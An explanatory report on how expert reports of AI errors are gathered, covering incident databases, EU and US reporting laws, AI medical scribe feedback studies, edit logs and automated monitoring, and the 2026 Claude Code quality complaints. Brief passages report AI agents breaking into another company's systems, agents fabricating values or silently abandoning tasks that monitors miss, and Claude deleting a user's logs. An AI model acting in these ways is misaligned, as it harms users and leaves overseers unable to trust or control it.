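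So it makes sense to divide the work. Hospitals can collect the reports, an outside body can pool them, and the developer can receive copies and investigate. Overlapping sources are useful too. Wei and Heim's longer version (2025) describes a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, in which most reports came through one central system but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already sent in.

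### What the public incident databases record

Several outside bodies already collect AI incidents, and three of the best-known collections are open to the public.

The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors filter the submissions before publishing them. A leaderboard of contributors encourages people to submit more. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society rather than from the companies that make or use AI.

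The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world and classifies the stories that involve AI. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. Its definition includes events that could have caused harm, but it covers only events that have become public.

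These collections help people see what kinds of harm AI can contribute to, and they have given researchers material for classifying it. They are much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its scribe is getting worse. If a newspaper reported that a patient went to hospital after following a shortened steroid schedule, the story might become one entry, perhaps with the product's name. The entry would not show whether the scribe drops steps in one note in 200 or one in 200,000, which version was responsible, or whether the vendor has since fixed the problem. If a doctor had restored the schedule before signing the note, the error would not have reached the newspaper or the collection.

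Many entries don't describe a fault in a model. Dai and colleagues cite one about New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The complaint is about what the police did, and it would stand even if the software had identified everyone correctly. Because the entries cover every kind of AI system, adding them up mostly produces a count of news events by type and severity.

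Even that tally is rough, because the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes and nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the field has no agreed way to count a recurring failure. If one model omits the tapering steps for a thousand patients in ninety hospitals, that could be counted as one incident, ninety or a thousand.

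All three databases could in principle accept the doctor's report, since they cover hazards as well as harm. But it would be a single entry about a scribe among stories about deepfakes and self-driving cars, with few similar reports. To evaluate one product, an administrator has to repeatedly ask that product's users for reports.

### How much to accept

Gailmard and colleagues propose that the law start with a narrow list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges after release. The main developers would have to report these, because they know most about how their systems fail. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser problems voluntarily. The proposal draws on 21 studies of US reporting systems and a comparison of 11 such systems, from drug safety to data breaches.

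They worry most that a broad duty to report would make the serious reports hard to find. An agency with few staff would receive thousands of minor and inconsistent accounts, and companies facing a vague or expensive obligation might do the minimum. A short list of reportable events gives the agency time to learn the work before it takes on more. The FDA started Sentinel, its programme for monitoring drug safety in health records, with a few kinds of event and expanded it later.

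Four other recommendations go with the short list:

- Lawmakers should let the agency revise the list as the technology changes. California has amended its data-breach law several times, for instance to add biometric data.
- Companies that report promptly and honestly should have some protection from punishment, unless they were wilfully negligent.
- Compulsory and voluntary reports should feed the same effort, because each catches events that the other misses.
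- Agencies should share reports with one another and give researchers and the public some access. All 11 systems do this in some form, although the aviation scheme releases only anonymised reports.

Gailmard and colleagues admit that a short list could draw scarce resources towards speculative dangers when known problems such as bias also need attention. They also concede that reports are of little use if the people who encounter an error can't recognise it.

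Longpre and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their form, FLARE-AI, accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. They found that people often can't work out what a reporting channel accepts. Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities, for example, defines four categories of attack through prompts but accepts only three of them, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Somebody who guesses wrong or gives up may have found a real problem. FLARE-AI sorts reports with a few early questions, such as whether harm has already occurred, but accepting every kind of report means the form needs more questions to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker sorting.

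The two proposals are more compatible than they look. Gailmard and colleagues mainly address what a company must tell the government, while Longpre and colleagues mainly address which reports a form should reject. A country could have both a short list of what companies must report and a voluntary form that accepts any report. The proposals still differ on how much effort minor reports deserve.

Evidence from medicine suggests that near misses deserve a good deal of attention. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further than Gailmard and colleagues and recommends that developers be required to report near misses too. However, Wei and Heim warn that a scheme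 with a very low reporting threshold can fill up with ordinary product complaints.

Companies can use the wording of a short list to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A list of AI incidents that mentions only "malfunctions" would leave a similar loophole, since a vendor could argue that an AI scribe that shortens a dosing schedule is summarising as designed.

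When reports come from experts, it is better to accept a broad range of them. Gailmard and colleagues worry about receiving too many reports, which is a real danger for a national agency that hears from millions of users. A hospital with a few hundred doctors, most of whom report nothing, gets too few. It could accept reports of any wrong output that might have affected a patient's care, whether or not the doctor caught it, and pass complaints about slow loading or clumsy style to IT support.

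### Legal duties in December 2026

The legal duties to report AI incidents are mostly about severe harm, and some of them have not started.

In the EU, the reporting duty that matters now applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act describes as having "systemic risk". Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

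Article 73 places a wider duty on companies that provide high-risk AI systems in areas such as medical devices or recruitment. Its starting date is not entirely clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but the EU has since passed the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the main rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of them and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

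On the most likely reading, the vendor of a high-risk product has no duty to report under Article 73 before December 2027, though a cautious vendor would ask a lawyer. The postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the reporting duty is not postponed. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, written before the final vote, counted incident reporting as part of the delayed regime.

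California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident" but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. The thresholds and the EU and California deadlines below follow Sidhu and colleagues' account.

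| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Probably no practical effect until December 2027 |
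| California SB 53 | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

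At federal level, the White House has relied on recommendations and promises. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards on responding to AI incidents and a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, but Gailmard and colleagues judge that it stopped short of a full reporting system. The White House's 29 September 2026 accord with AI companies is a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither the plan nor the accord gives a doctor's report legal force. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would add incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

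Most expert reports fall far below these thresholds, as the missing tapering schedule shows. If the doctor restores the schedule before signing, nobody is harmed, and no law in the table requires a report. If she misses it, and the patient stops prednisone abruptly and spends a week in hospital, that is serious harm to health, which Article 73 covers even when an AI system causes it indirectly. But the vendor would have to report it only once the duty applies, and only if the scribe counted as high-risk, which a product that merely drafts notes may not. In California the injury wouldn't qualify, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and the law reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

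In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The high thresholds are hard to reconcile with one of the EU's aims. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that will help authorities spot harmful patterns. Doctors' corrections would show a pattern of omitted dosing steps long before anyone died, but vendors wouldn't have to send those corrections to anyone.

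New York will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as well as developers. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A doctor could fill in most of this, but she would not be able to explain why the event qualifies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to what she needs. Wei and Heim note that the rules require providers to give users a channel for reporting problems, although companies are only required to pass on illegal content to the government.

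For the next few years, most expert reports will go through voluntary schemes, but the administrator still has to watch for the rare one that triggers a legal reporting deadline. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for regulators, so a hospital that uses a form like this should have somebody read every report of actual harm on the day it arrives and decide whether the vendor, the hospital or both must notify an authority.

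## Collecting reports inside the product

The easiest place to report an error is the screen where it appears. A doctor who notices that a draft is missing a tapering schedule can press a thumbs-down button beside it and type a line about the problem. The product can attach the draft to her report. She doesn't need to know who runs the reporting scheme or whether the error counts as an incident.

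### What a feedback button captures

A thumbs-down shows only that somebody disliked an answer. Some feedback forms also collect enough detail to start an investigation. For Gemini's features in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs, Google collects the rating, a problem the user picks from a list (such as "not factually correct") and a free-text comment. If the user leaves the relevant boxes ticked, Google also collects the prompt, the documents Gemini drew on and the output. In the separate Gemini app, business customers can send only the rating.

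Even the fuller version has no field for the correct answer or for how much harm the error could have done, so the developer learns these only if the expert types them in. A button beside the draft is also little help with errors found after the doctor has closed the draft, as when a pharmacist phones three days later about an incomplete prednisone schedule.

A report can also arrive without the evidence needed to check it. Claude can read files in connected services such as Google Drive, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, feedback excludes raw content from those services unless the user has copied it into the chat. If a lawyer reports that Claude misread a contract in Google Drive, Anthropic may receive Claude's answer but not the contract.

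None of the three companies' descriptions lists the model's version, although Anthropic's terms for businesses include "model settings". The developer can presumably work out which version produced a stored conversation, but a hospital that has only the doctor's comment can't.

### What the companies do with feedback

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a response on a personal account may send the entire conversation into training even if the user has opted out. The table gives the terms in late 2026 and also draws on OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers Gemini Notebook, a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents.

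| Product | What a rating sends | Retention | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | The entire conversation | No period given | Possible, even after opting out |
| OpenAI's Playground, a test page for businesses that build on its models | The conversation so far, with uploaded files, once the organisation's owner has switched feedback on | No period given | Yes |
| Claude, personal accounts | The entire conversation, with style and preference settings | Up to 5 years | Possible |
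| Claude, business accounts | The same, plus model settings | Up to 5 years | Possible, although Anthropic doesn't train on other business data by default |
| Gemini in Workspace | Rating, problem and comment; prompt, sources and output if the user agrees | Up to 18 months | Not for the models behind Workspace's AI features |
| Gemini Notebook, personal accounts | Prompts, sources, uploads and outputs, which human reviewers may read | Up to 3 years | Possible |

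These terms make it hard for professionals to report errors in confidential work. Google asks Notebook users to leave confidential information out of their feedback. OpenAI asks the same of organisations that share Playground data, and also requires them to have permission to share it. But the feedback button sends the whole conversation, so a lawyer who pasted a client's contract into her first message can't report an error in the ninth answer without sending the contract too. She could ask the question again in a new chat with invented names, but the error might not recur.

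Stricter terms protect the client but limit what the developer can learn from error reports. When somebody with a work account rates an answer in Gemini Notebook, Google's reviewers don't see the uploads or the answer, so they can't see what went wrong. The owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can switch off the feedback button, and a law firm has reason to do so. The firm then needs its own channel, where a colleague bound by the same duty of confidence can read the full exchange and send the developer a version without the client's details.

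Anthropic also detaches feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Google does so before its reviewers read Notebook feedback. This protects the person reporting but makes it hard to ask them what the right answer was. It may also keep analysts from noticing that many of the comments came from one person.

### The University of California study

The scribe study by Dai and colleagues describes in unusual detail what doctors write in a comment box. Outpatient doctors could choose to use the scribe, made by Abridge, and could comment on each note inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used it in 50,123 consultations. They wrote 467 comments, covering 0.93% of the consultations. Only 55 physicians wrote any, and one wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

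To find themes, the researchers used software that turns each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings, and then groups the similar comments. On the first attempt, the software set aside 148 comments as noise, although they clearly included safety problems. Some of the groups it formed had nothing to do with safety. One was praise for getting the "s" in "restless legs syndrome" right, and another contained fragments such as "Hi" and "two things:".

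The researchers read through the groups, removed 77 comments from groups that were positive, uninformative or irrelevant, and ran the software again on the remaining 390. This second run separated the types of error more clearly.

| Group | Comments | Share | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses, vague tapering instructions |
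| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms of sleep disorders, missing phone number of the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns, overly formal language |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing discussion of surgery, diagnoses or examination findings |
| Mistaken identity | 37 | 9.5% | Statements attributed to the wrong person |
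| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% | Examination findings in the section for the patient's history |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised conclusions and next steps |
| History and plan together | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, or plans that include things nobody discussed |

Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5% of the 390 "safety-related" comments, but that share depends on what the researchers filtered out. The 390 still include 95 comments in the groups for wording and formatting. Without those, medication errors would make up 24.4%.

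The sleep medicine group appears to come largely from one sleep specialist who commented often. A hospital reading the table might conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine, when the comments show only that it made some errors there. The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments per physician. For the five physicians who had more, they kept the ten closest to that physician's average. The groups became no clearer. A sleep group of 13 comments remained, probably because the comments closest to a sleep specialist's average are likely to be about sleep. It would have been simpler to show how many physicians contributed to each group.

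Dai and colleagues warn that the comments signal that safety problems exist but can't show how common they are. The 72 medication comments from 50,123 consultations work out to about one in 700, but doctors probably didn't report every medication error. Of the 470 physicians, 415 wrote no comments, and Fox and colleagues found failures in nearly a third of the scribe notes they audited. The 18.5% also isn't the share of the scribe's errors that involve medication, because doctors are probably more likely to report a wrong dose than a clumsy sentence.

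The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other scribes. Some praised the scribes for preventing the typing mistakes that doctors make while listening to a patient. Others described invented diagnoses and incorrect immunisation records. Five times as many physicians responded to the survey as used the comment box, but the survey covered general impressions, which are hard to trace to a particular note.

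### When and what to ask

A scheme can use both methods, with a permanent button for specific errors and an occasional survey for impressions that build up slowly. The button should stay after the launch period, because the physicians' comments weren't concentrated in their early consultations.

The product could show a pop-up question when a doctor has just changed a drug or a dose, while she still has the error in front of her. It could also ask about a random sample of notes. Asking after every note would mostly teach doctors to close the pop-up. Sampling one note in 50 would have meant about 1,000 requests in the University of California study, and if most doctors had answered, the hospital could have estimated how often they notice errors.

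Dai and colleagues suggest guiding doctors towards safety problems when they comment. The product could do much of this by adding a one-tap question about whether the error could have affected the patient's care or only concerned wording or layout. The doctor can judge this better than software that sorts comments by topic. A preference for bullet points is harmless, but a planned treatment listed in the history section might make the next doctor think the patient has already had it.

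A hospital of this size can start without clustering the comments. The physicians wrote about one comment a day, so a pharmacist could have read them all. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, summarised the comments reasonably well once the researchers had filtered and grouped them.

### Whether to count edits as silent reports

Doctors who never press the button still correct their notes, and the product can record what they change. In Dai and colleagues' proposal for aggregated reporting, each report includes the scribe's text, the edit history and the doctor's comment.

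Edits are far more common than comments. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions of 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians. They divided the changes into 713 passages, of which 195 (27.3%) involved medication. In one, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a usable twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. Only 7.2% involved style, such as politeness or how certain a statement sounded. But Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts were wrong, so the 195 passages can't all be counted as medication errors.

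Clinicians often edit AI-drafted notes for reasons other than correcting mistakes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Of these, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. A neurosurgeon added weeks of physical therapy to the history because insurers wanted to see them before approving an operation. An edit log would contain all these changes without showing which ones corrected a mistake.

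Large edit logs can reveal patterns that hardly anyone would report, but the counts must be interpreted carefully. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 draft sections with their final versions and looked for words that express uncertainty. Where clinicians replaced text, they introduced such words into 4,803 sections that had none and removed them entirely from 3,135. This difference could mean that the AI drafts were overconfident, but the replacement text was also longer. Based on the paper's average lengths, there were about 2.9 such words per 100 before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase may come from clinicians writing more. The interviews are better evidence of overconfidence, because several clinicians described saying "possibly" and getting a draft that treated the diagnosis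 as definite.

Additions are especially hard to interpret. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 consultations in which clinicians had used a commercial scribe. The researchers, all of whom have ties to Abridge, estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. For instance, the doctor may have added a test result that arrived after the visit. Jeong and colleagues sort edits by three questions:

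- Does the edit change clinical content, or only style and layout?
- Does the information given to the model support the change?
- Would clinicians in general want the change, or is it one person's preference?

When the doctor adds the prednisone schedule to the draft, her edit is a good silent report if she dictated the schedule and the scribe left it out. But if she thought of it only after the patient had gone, the scribe made no error. Somebody has to compare the edit with the recording or transcript to tell these cases apart.

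Training a model on unsorted edits can make the product worse, because the model may learn to add test results that aren't in its input. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits increased unsupported content, while training on a filtered set kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the problem.

Edits are therefore worth logging, but only as leads. When a doctor adds a dose that the transcript contains, the product can ask her whether the draft was wrong, and she can turn the edit into a report with one tap. The log will still miss every error that the doctor overlooked.

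### Having a model read every conversation

A developer can also have a model look for problems in all conversations, including those of the 415 physicians who never commented. *Clio* (2024) describes an early system of this general kind, built by Anthropic. A model first summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, a model labels the groups, and staff can browse from broad topics such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

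Clio was built mainly to show what people use Claude for, so a large group of questions about steroids wouldn't show whether Claude's answers were right. Its privacy rules can also hide rare errors. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50. If thirty doctors received the same incorrect tapering schedule, Clio could remove their conversations or put them in a larger group about medication.

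Newer systems can look for failures directly. To build a test for search engines, *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to check a set of real chatbot conversations for ignored instructions, broken formatting rules and unjustified changes such as converting a unit. This approach could work well for the tapering error. If the transcript contains the full schedule and the note doesn't, a model can find the omission without a report, even when the doctor has missed it.

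The best current models have extensive medical and legal knowledge, so lack of expertise is no longer the main obstacle to using them to find errors. They can still miss errors that depend on facts missing from the text they are given. Suppose the doctor says "fifteen milligrams" of prednisone and the scribe transcribes it as "fifty". The note matches the transcript, and both doses are plausible. The doctor knows what she said, but a model given only the text would need the recording, the prescription or the patient's earlier notes to detect the error.

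In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found a similar limit in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A check for unfinished work caught all seven tasks that agents had silently abandoned, but the automatic monitors caught only one of three naturally occurring fabrications. Detecting plausible but wrong values required an outside source for comparison. These samples are small, and another detector in the paper caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey had deliberately provoked, so the limit applies more to missing facts than to made-up content in general.

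People have also outperformed automatic checks in at least one working product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks missed most of its silent failures. People found about 70% of those failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow. The team then set aside 30 minutes a week for this reading, which continued to find more than the automatic checks did. A model that reviewed each day's output found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly reported that a text was cut off.

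The follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), tested an automated observer meant to do the human reader's job. In the 12 days when its verdicts counted, it raised no alarms. The paper rightly doesn't call this a success, since a period without alarms can't show how accurate the alarms would have been. Both papers concern a single system, and the person reading its output was an ordinary user rather than a specialist.

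Reading everything also requires the developer to have access to it. Some business customers choose settings under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data, which leaves it little to search later. Hospitals and law firms are among the most likely to want these settings. They could run the reading model on their own systems, but then each would see only its own cases.

Expert reports and machine reading work best together. The hospital can learn what to look for from one doctor's comment about a missing schedule, then use a model to search every transcript for dictated tapering schedules and check whether the steps reached the draft. A clinician would still have to check a sample of the results, including some notes that the model had passed. The hospital could then estimate how many schedules were dictated and how many of those the scribe had shortened, which it could not do from the 467 comments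 alone.

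## Collecting reports from forums, social media and expert-kept lists

Experts also describe AI errors in public, on programmers' forums, on Reddit and in professional groups. An outside body can read these posts without the developer's permission, which it can't do with comments that doctors type into an AI scribe. But posts usually omit the transcript, and often omit the version or the date of the error.

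### Turning a post into a report

Suppose a rheumatologist writes on a doctors' forum: "Third time this month our scribe has turned my pred taper into 'taper as discussed'. Anyone else?" An administrator can turn her complaint into a usable report in five steps:

1. Choose the sources. The administrator lists the forums where the relevant specialists discuss their work and keeps the list stable. Adding a busy forum in June would make errors seem to jump in June.
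2. Filter the posts. A search for product names finds candidates, and a language model picks out those that describe a specific error. The search has to include slang such as "pred" for prednisone, and somebody should read a sample of the rejected posts.
3. Extract the facts: the product and model, the date, the task, the wrong output and the correct one. If the author left something out, the field stays blank. The date of the post may not be the date of the error, and "this month" gives only a range.
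4. Link repeated accounts. The doctor may post in two groups, and a newsletter may repeat her story. These belong in one record, but if eight other doctors reply that it happens to them too, each reply is a separate report.
5. Contact the author and ask for the version, the draft with the patient's details removed, and what she dictated.

Even when a post names a model, it may be the wrong one. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Reddit users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passes some tasks to a smaller model, Haiku, and shows this only in its detailed logs. A programmer who blames the larger model, Opus, may therefore be describing Haiku's output.

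Contacting the author can settle such questions if she also reported the error inside the product. A user on the forum Hacker News supplied the reference numbers of five feedback reports. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts there as bcherny, read all five transcripts and checked the usage data. He replied that the user's settings were not to blame and that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented things, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with long reasoning were correct. An outside body couldn't have looked up the reference numbers, but it could have asked the user for the transcripts.

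### Consent, deleted posts and platform terms

Researchers who only read public posts have fairly light obligations. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Their university's ethics board decided that this was not human-subjects research, because the researchers neither intervened in the forum nor tried to identify anyone. They left out deleted posts. Nearly all the sample posts in the paper are invented, which protects the people who posted on the forum, since anyone can trace a real quotation with a search engine.

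An administrator who writes to authors can't rely on the same reasoning, because the purpose is to reach a particular person. The administrator should first take the plan to an ethics board or a privacy officer, and should tell each author in the message who is asking, what will happen to the answer and whether the developer will see it. The doctor can consent only for herself, so if her post includes a patient's age, town and rare disease, the administrator should remove those details before storing it, even though she published them. WEB-RADR, a European project that tested social media as a source for drug safety, wrote a framework for the ethics and handling of such data and sent recommendations to the European Medicines Agency.

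Platforms' terms may limit automated collection, commercial use and the sharing of copied text, and these terms can change. The administrator should therefore check them before starting and use the official interface where there is one. To collect reports from a closed professional group, the administrator also needs the moderators' permission, because the members weren't writing for outsiders.

If an author deletes a post, the administrator should delete the stored copy, but can keep an anonymous record that one doctor reported a missing schedule in May. This loses some useful evidence. A lawyer may delete a post after realising it reveals too much about a case, and the most detailed posts are the most likely to do so.

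### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can judge its work and are used to reporting bugs in public. In March 2026, many of them began complaining that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, which it described on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| What Anthropic changed | In effect | What users noticed |
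|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Began clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour; a bug then cleared it again on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, and probably usage limits that ran out too fast |
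| Told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The models had not changed, and companies that used them through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A report that gave only the model's name would have been nearly useless, because the investigators needed the version of Claude Code, the effort setting and whether the session had been idle.

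The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports her finding that from late February Claude had moved from reading several files before a change to editing straight away, and that it needed more correction. The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), posted by a GitHub user called benvanik, so a collector who missed the match would have counted one set of logs as two reports.

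The analysis was weaker than its size suggests. Claude wrote it and, according to the posted version, had also deleted the logs of most of January's work. The tool still worked well in January, so the comparison lacked much of its baseline. The analysis linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. It appeared on Hacker News on 6 April, in the thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. Cherny replied there within about four hours that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning.

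He was probably right about that, since Anthropic could see its own code and the users couldn't. But the users had correctly noticed a problem. On the day he replied, the default effort was still set to medium, and the bug that erased Claude's reasoning had been live for eleven days. A collector should therefore record the symptoms an expert reports separately from her theory of their cause, so that the report stays open if the theory is refuted.

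The three changes may not explain every complaint. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first change. Cherny's check of the five transcripts pointed to a different feature, introduced in early February, that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn.

### Why Anthropic took seven weeks

Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. On 1 April, for example, one programmer might have had the lower effort setting, another the bug, a third both, and a fourth neither. The third change came after the first two had ended, so the symptoms changed again as the earlier ones were going away. Anthropic didn't publish how many complaints it usually receives, so outsiders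 can't judge how unusual March was.

The company's tests and its staff's daily use did not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Even when staff tested the public build, an internal experiment and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most sessions. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Once the investigation focused on it, finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

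Anthropic described sessions that had been idle for an hour as a corner case. The independent developer Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. His habits may be unusual, but heavy users are also the most likely to write detailed reports. An AI developer that tests only new sessions can miss a failure that these users encounter every day.

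Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed instructions line by line. One test then showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

The difficulty of reading the complaints explains only part of the delay. Anthropic knew from the start that it had lowered the default effort, and its tests had already shown slightly worse results. Users began objecting soon after the change. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company took 34 days to restore the old default. That delay was mainly a decision about a trade-off. The bug was the detection problem, and Anthropic fixed it in 15 days.

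Anthropic publicly explained the problem 50 days after the first change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by then some users felt the company had been "gaslighting" them, because its early replies had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 3%, which came from one test of one of the three changes, and the true size of the decline remains unclear.

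Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because users had sent reports through the feedback command or "posted specific, reproducible examples online." Many posts saying that Claude had become stupid could show that something deserved attention, but engineers needed a session they could replay to find the cause.

Much the same thing had happened the year before. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It started investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It again found three causes, this time bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first bug had started on 5 August, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident in which Anthropic also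 thanks users for detailed reports. The company announced on 12 September that it had identified all the causes, and published its full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

The 2025 case also shows why experts can honestly disagree about whether a product has got worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, one bug affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Among customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. A programmer using Claude that way would have seen nothing wrong and might have dismissed a colleague's complaint.

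An outside body can check a wave of complaints by sending the same questions to the product every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests that caught at least three changes lasting several days. On some days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its other answers changed on the same days. In the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days. The questions were political, and the tests measured whether answers changed, not how good they were, but an administrator could do the same with fifty programming tasks or dictated consultations. The set should include long and interrupted sessions, because a set without them would also have missed the Claude Code bug.

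### What a large forum can reveal

In principle, software can also monitor a whole forum for new problems. Dai and colleagues did this with posts from r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find 128 recurring features, such as complaints about login or thanks to the chatbot. They removed features that were too general, too rare or off-topic, had a language model label the posts for the remaining features, and tracked the share of posts with each one.

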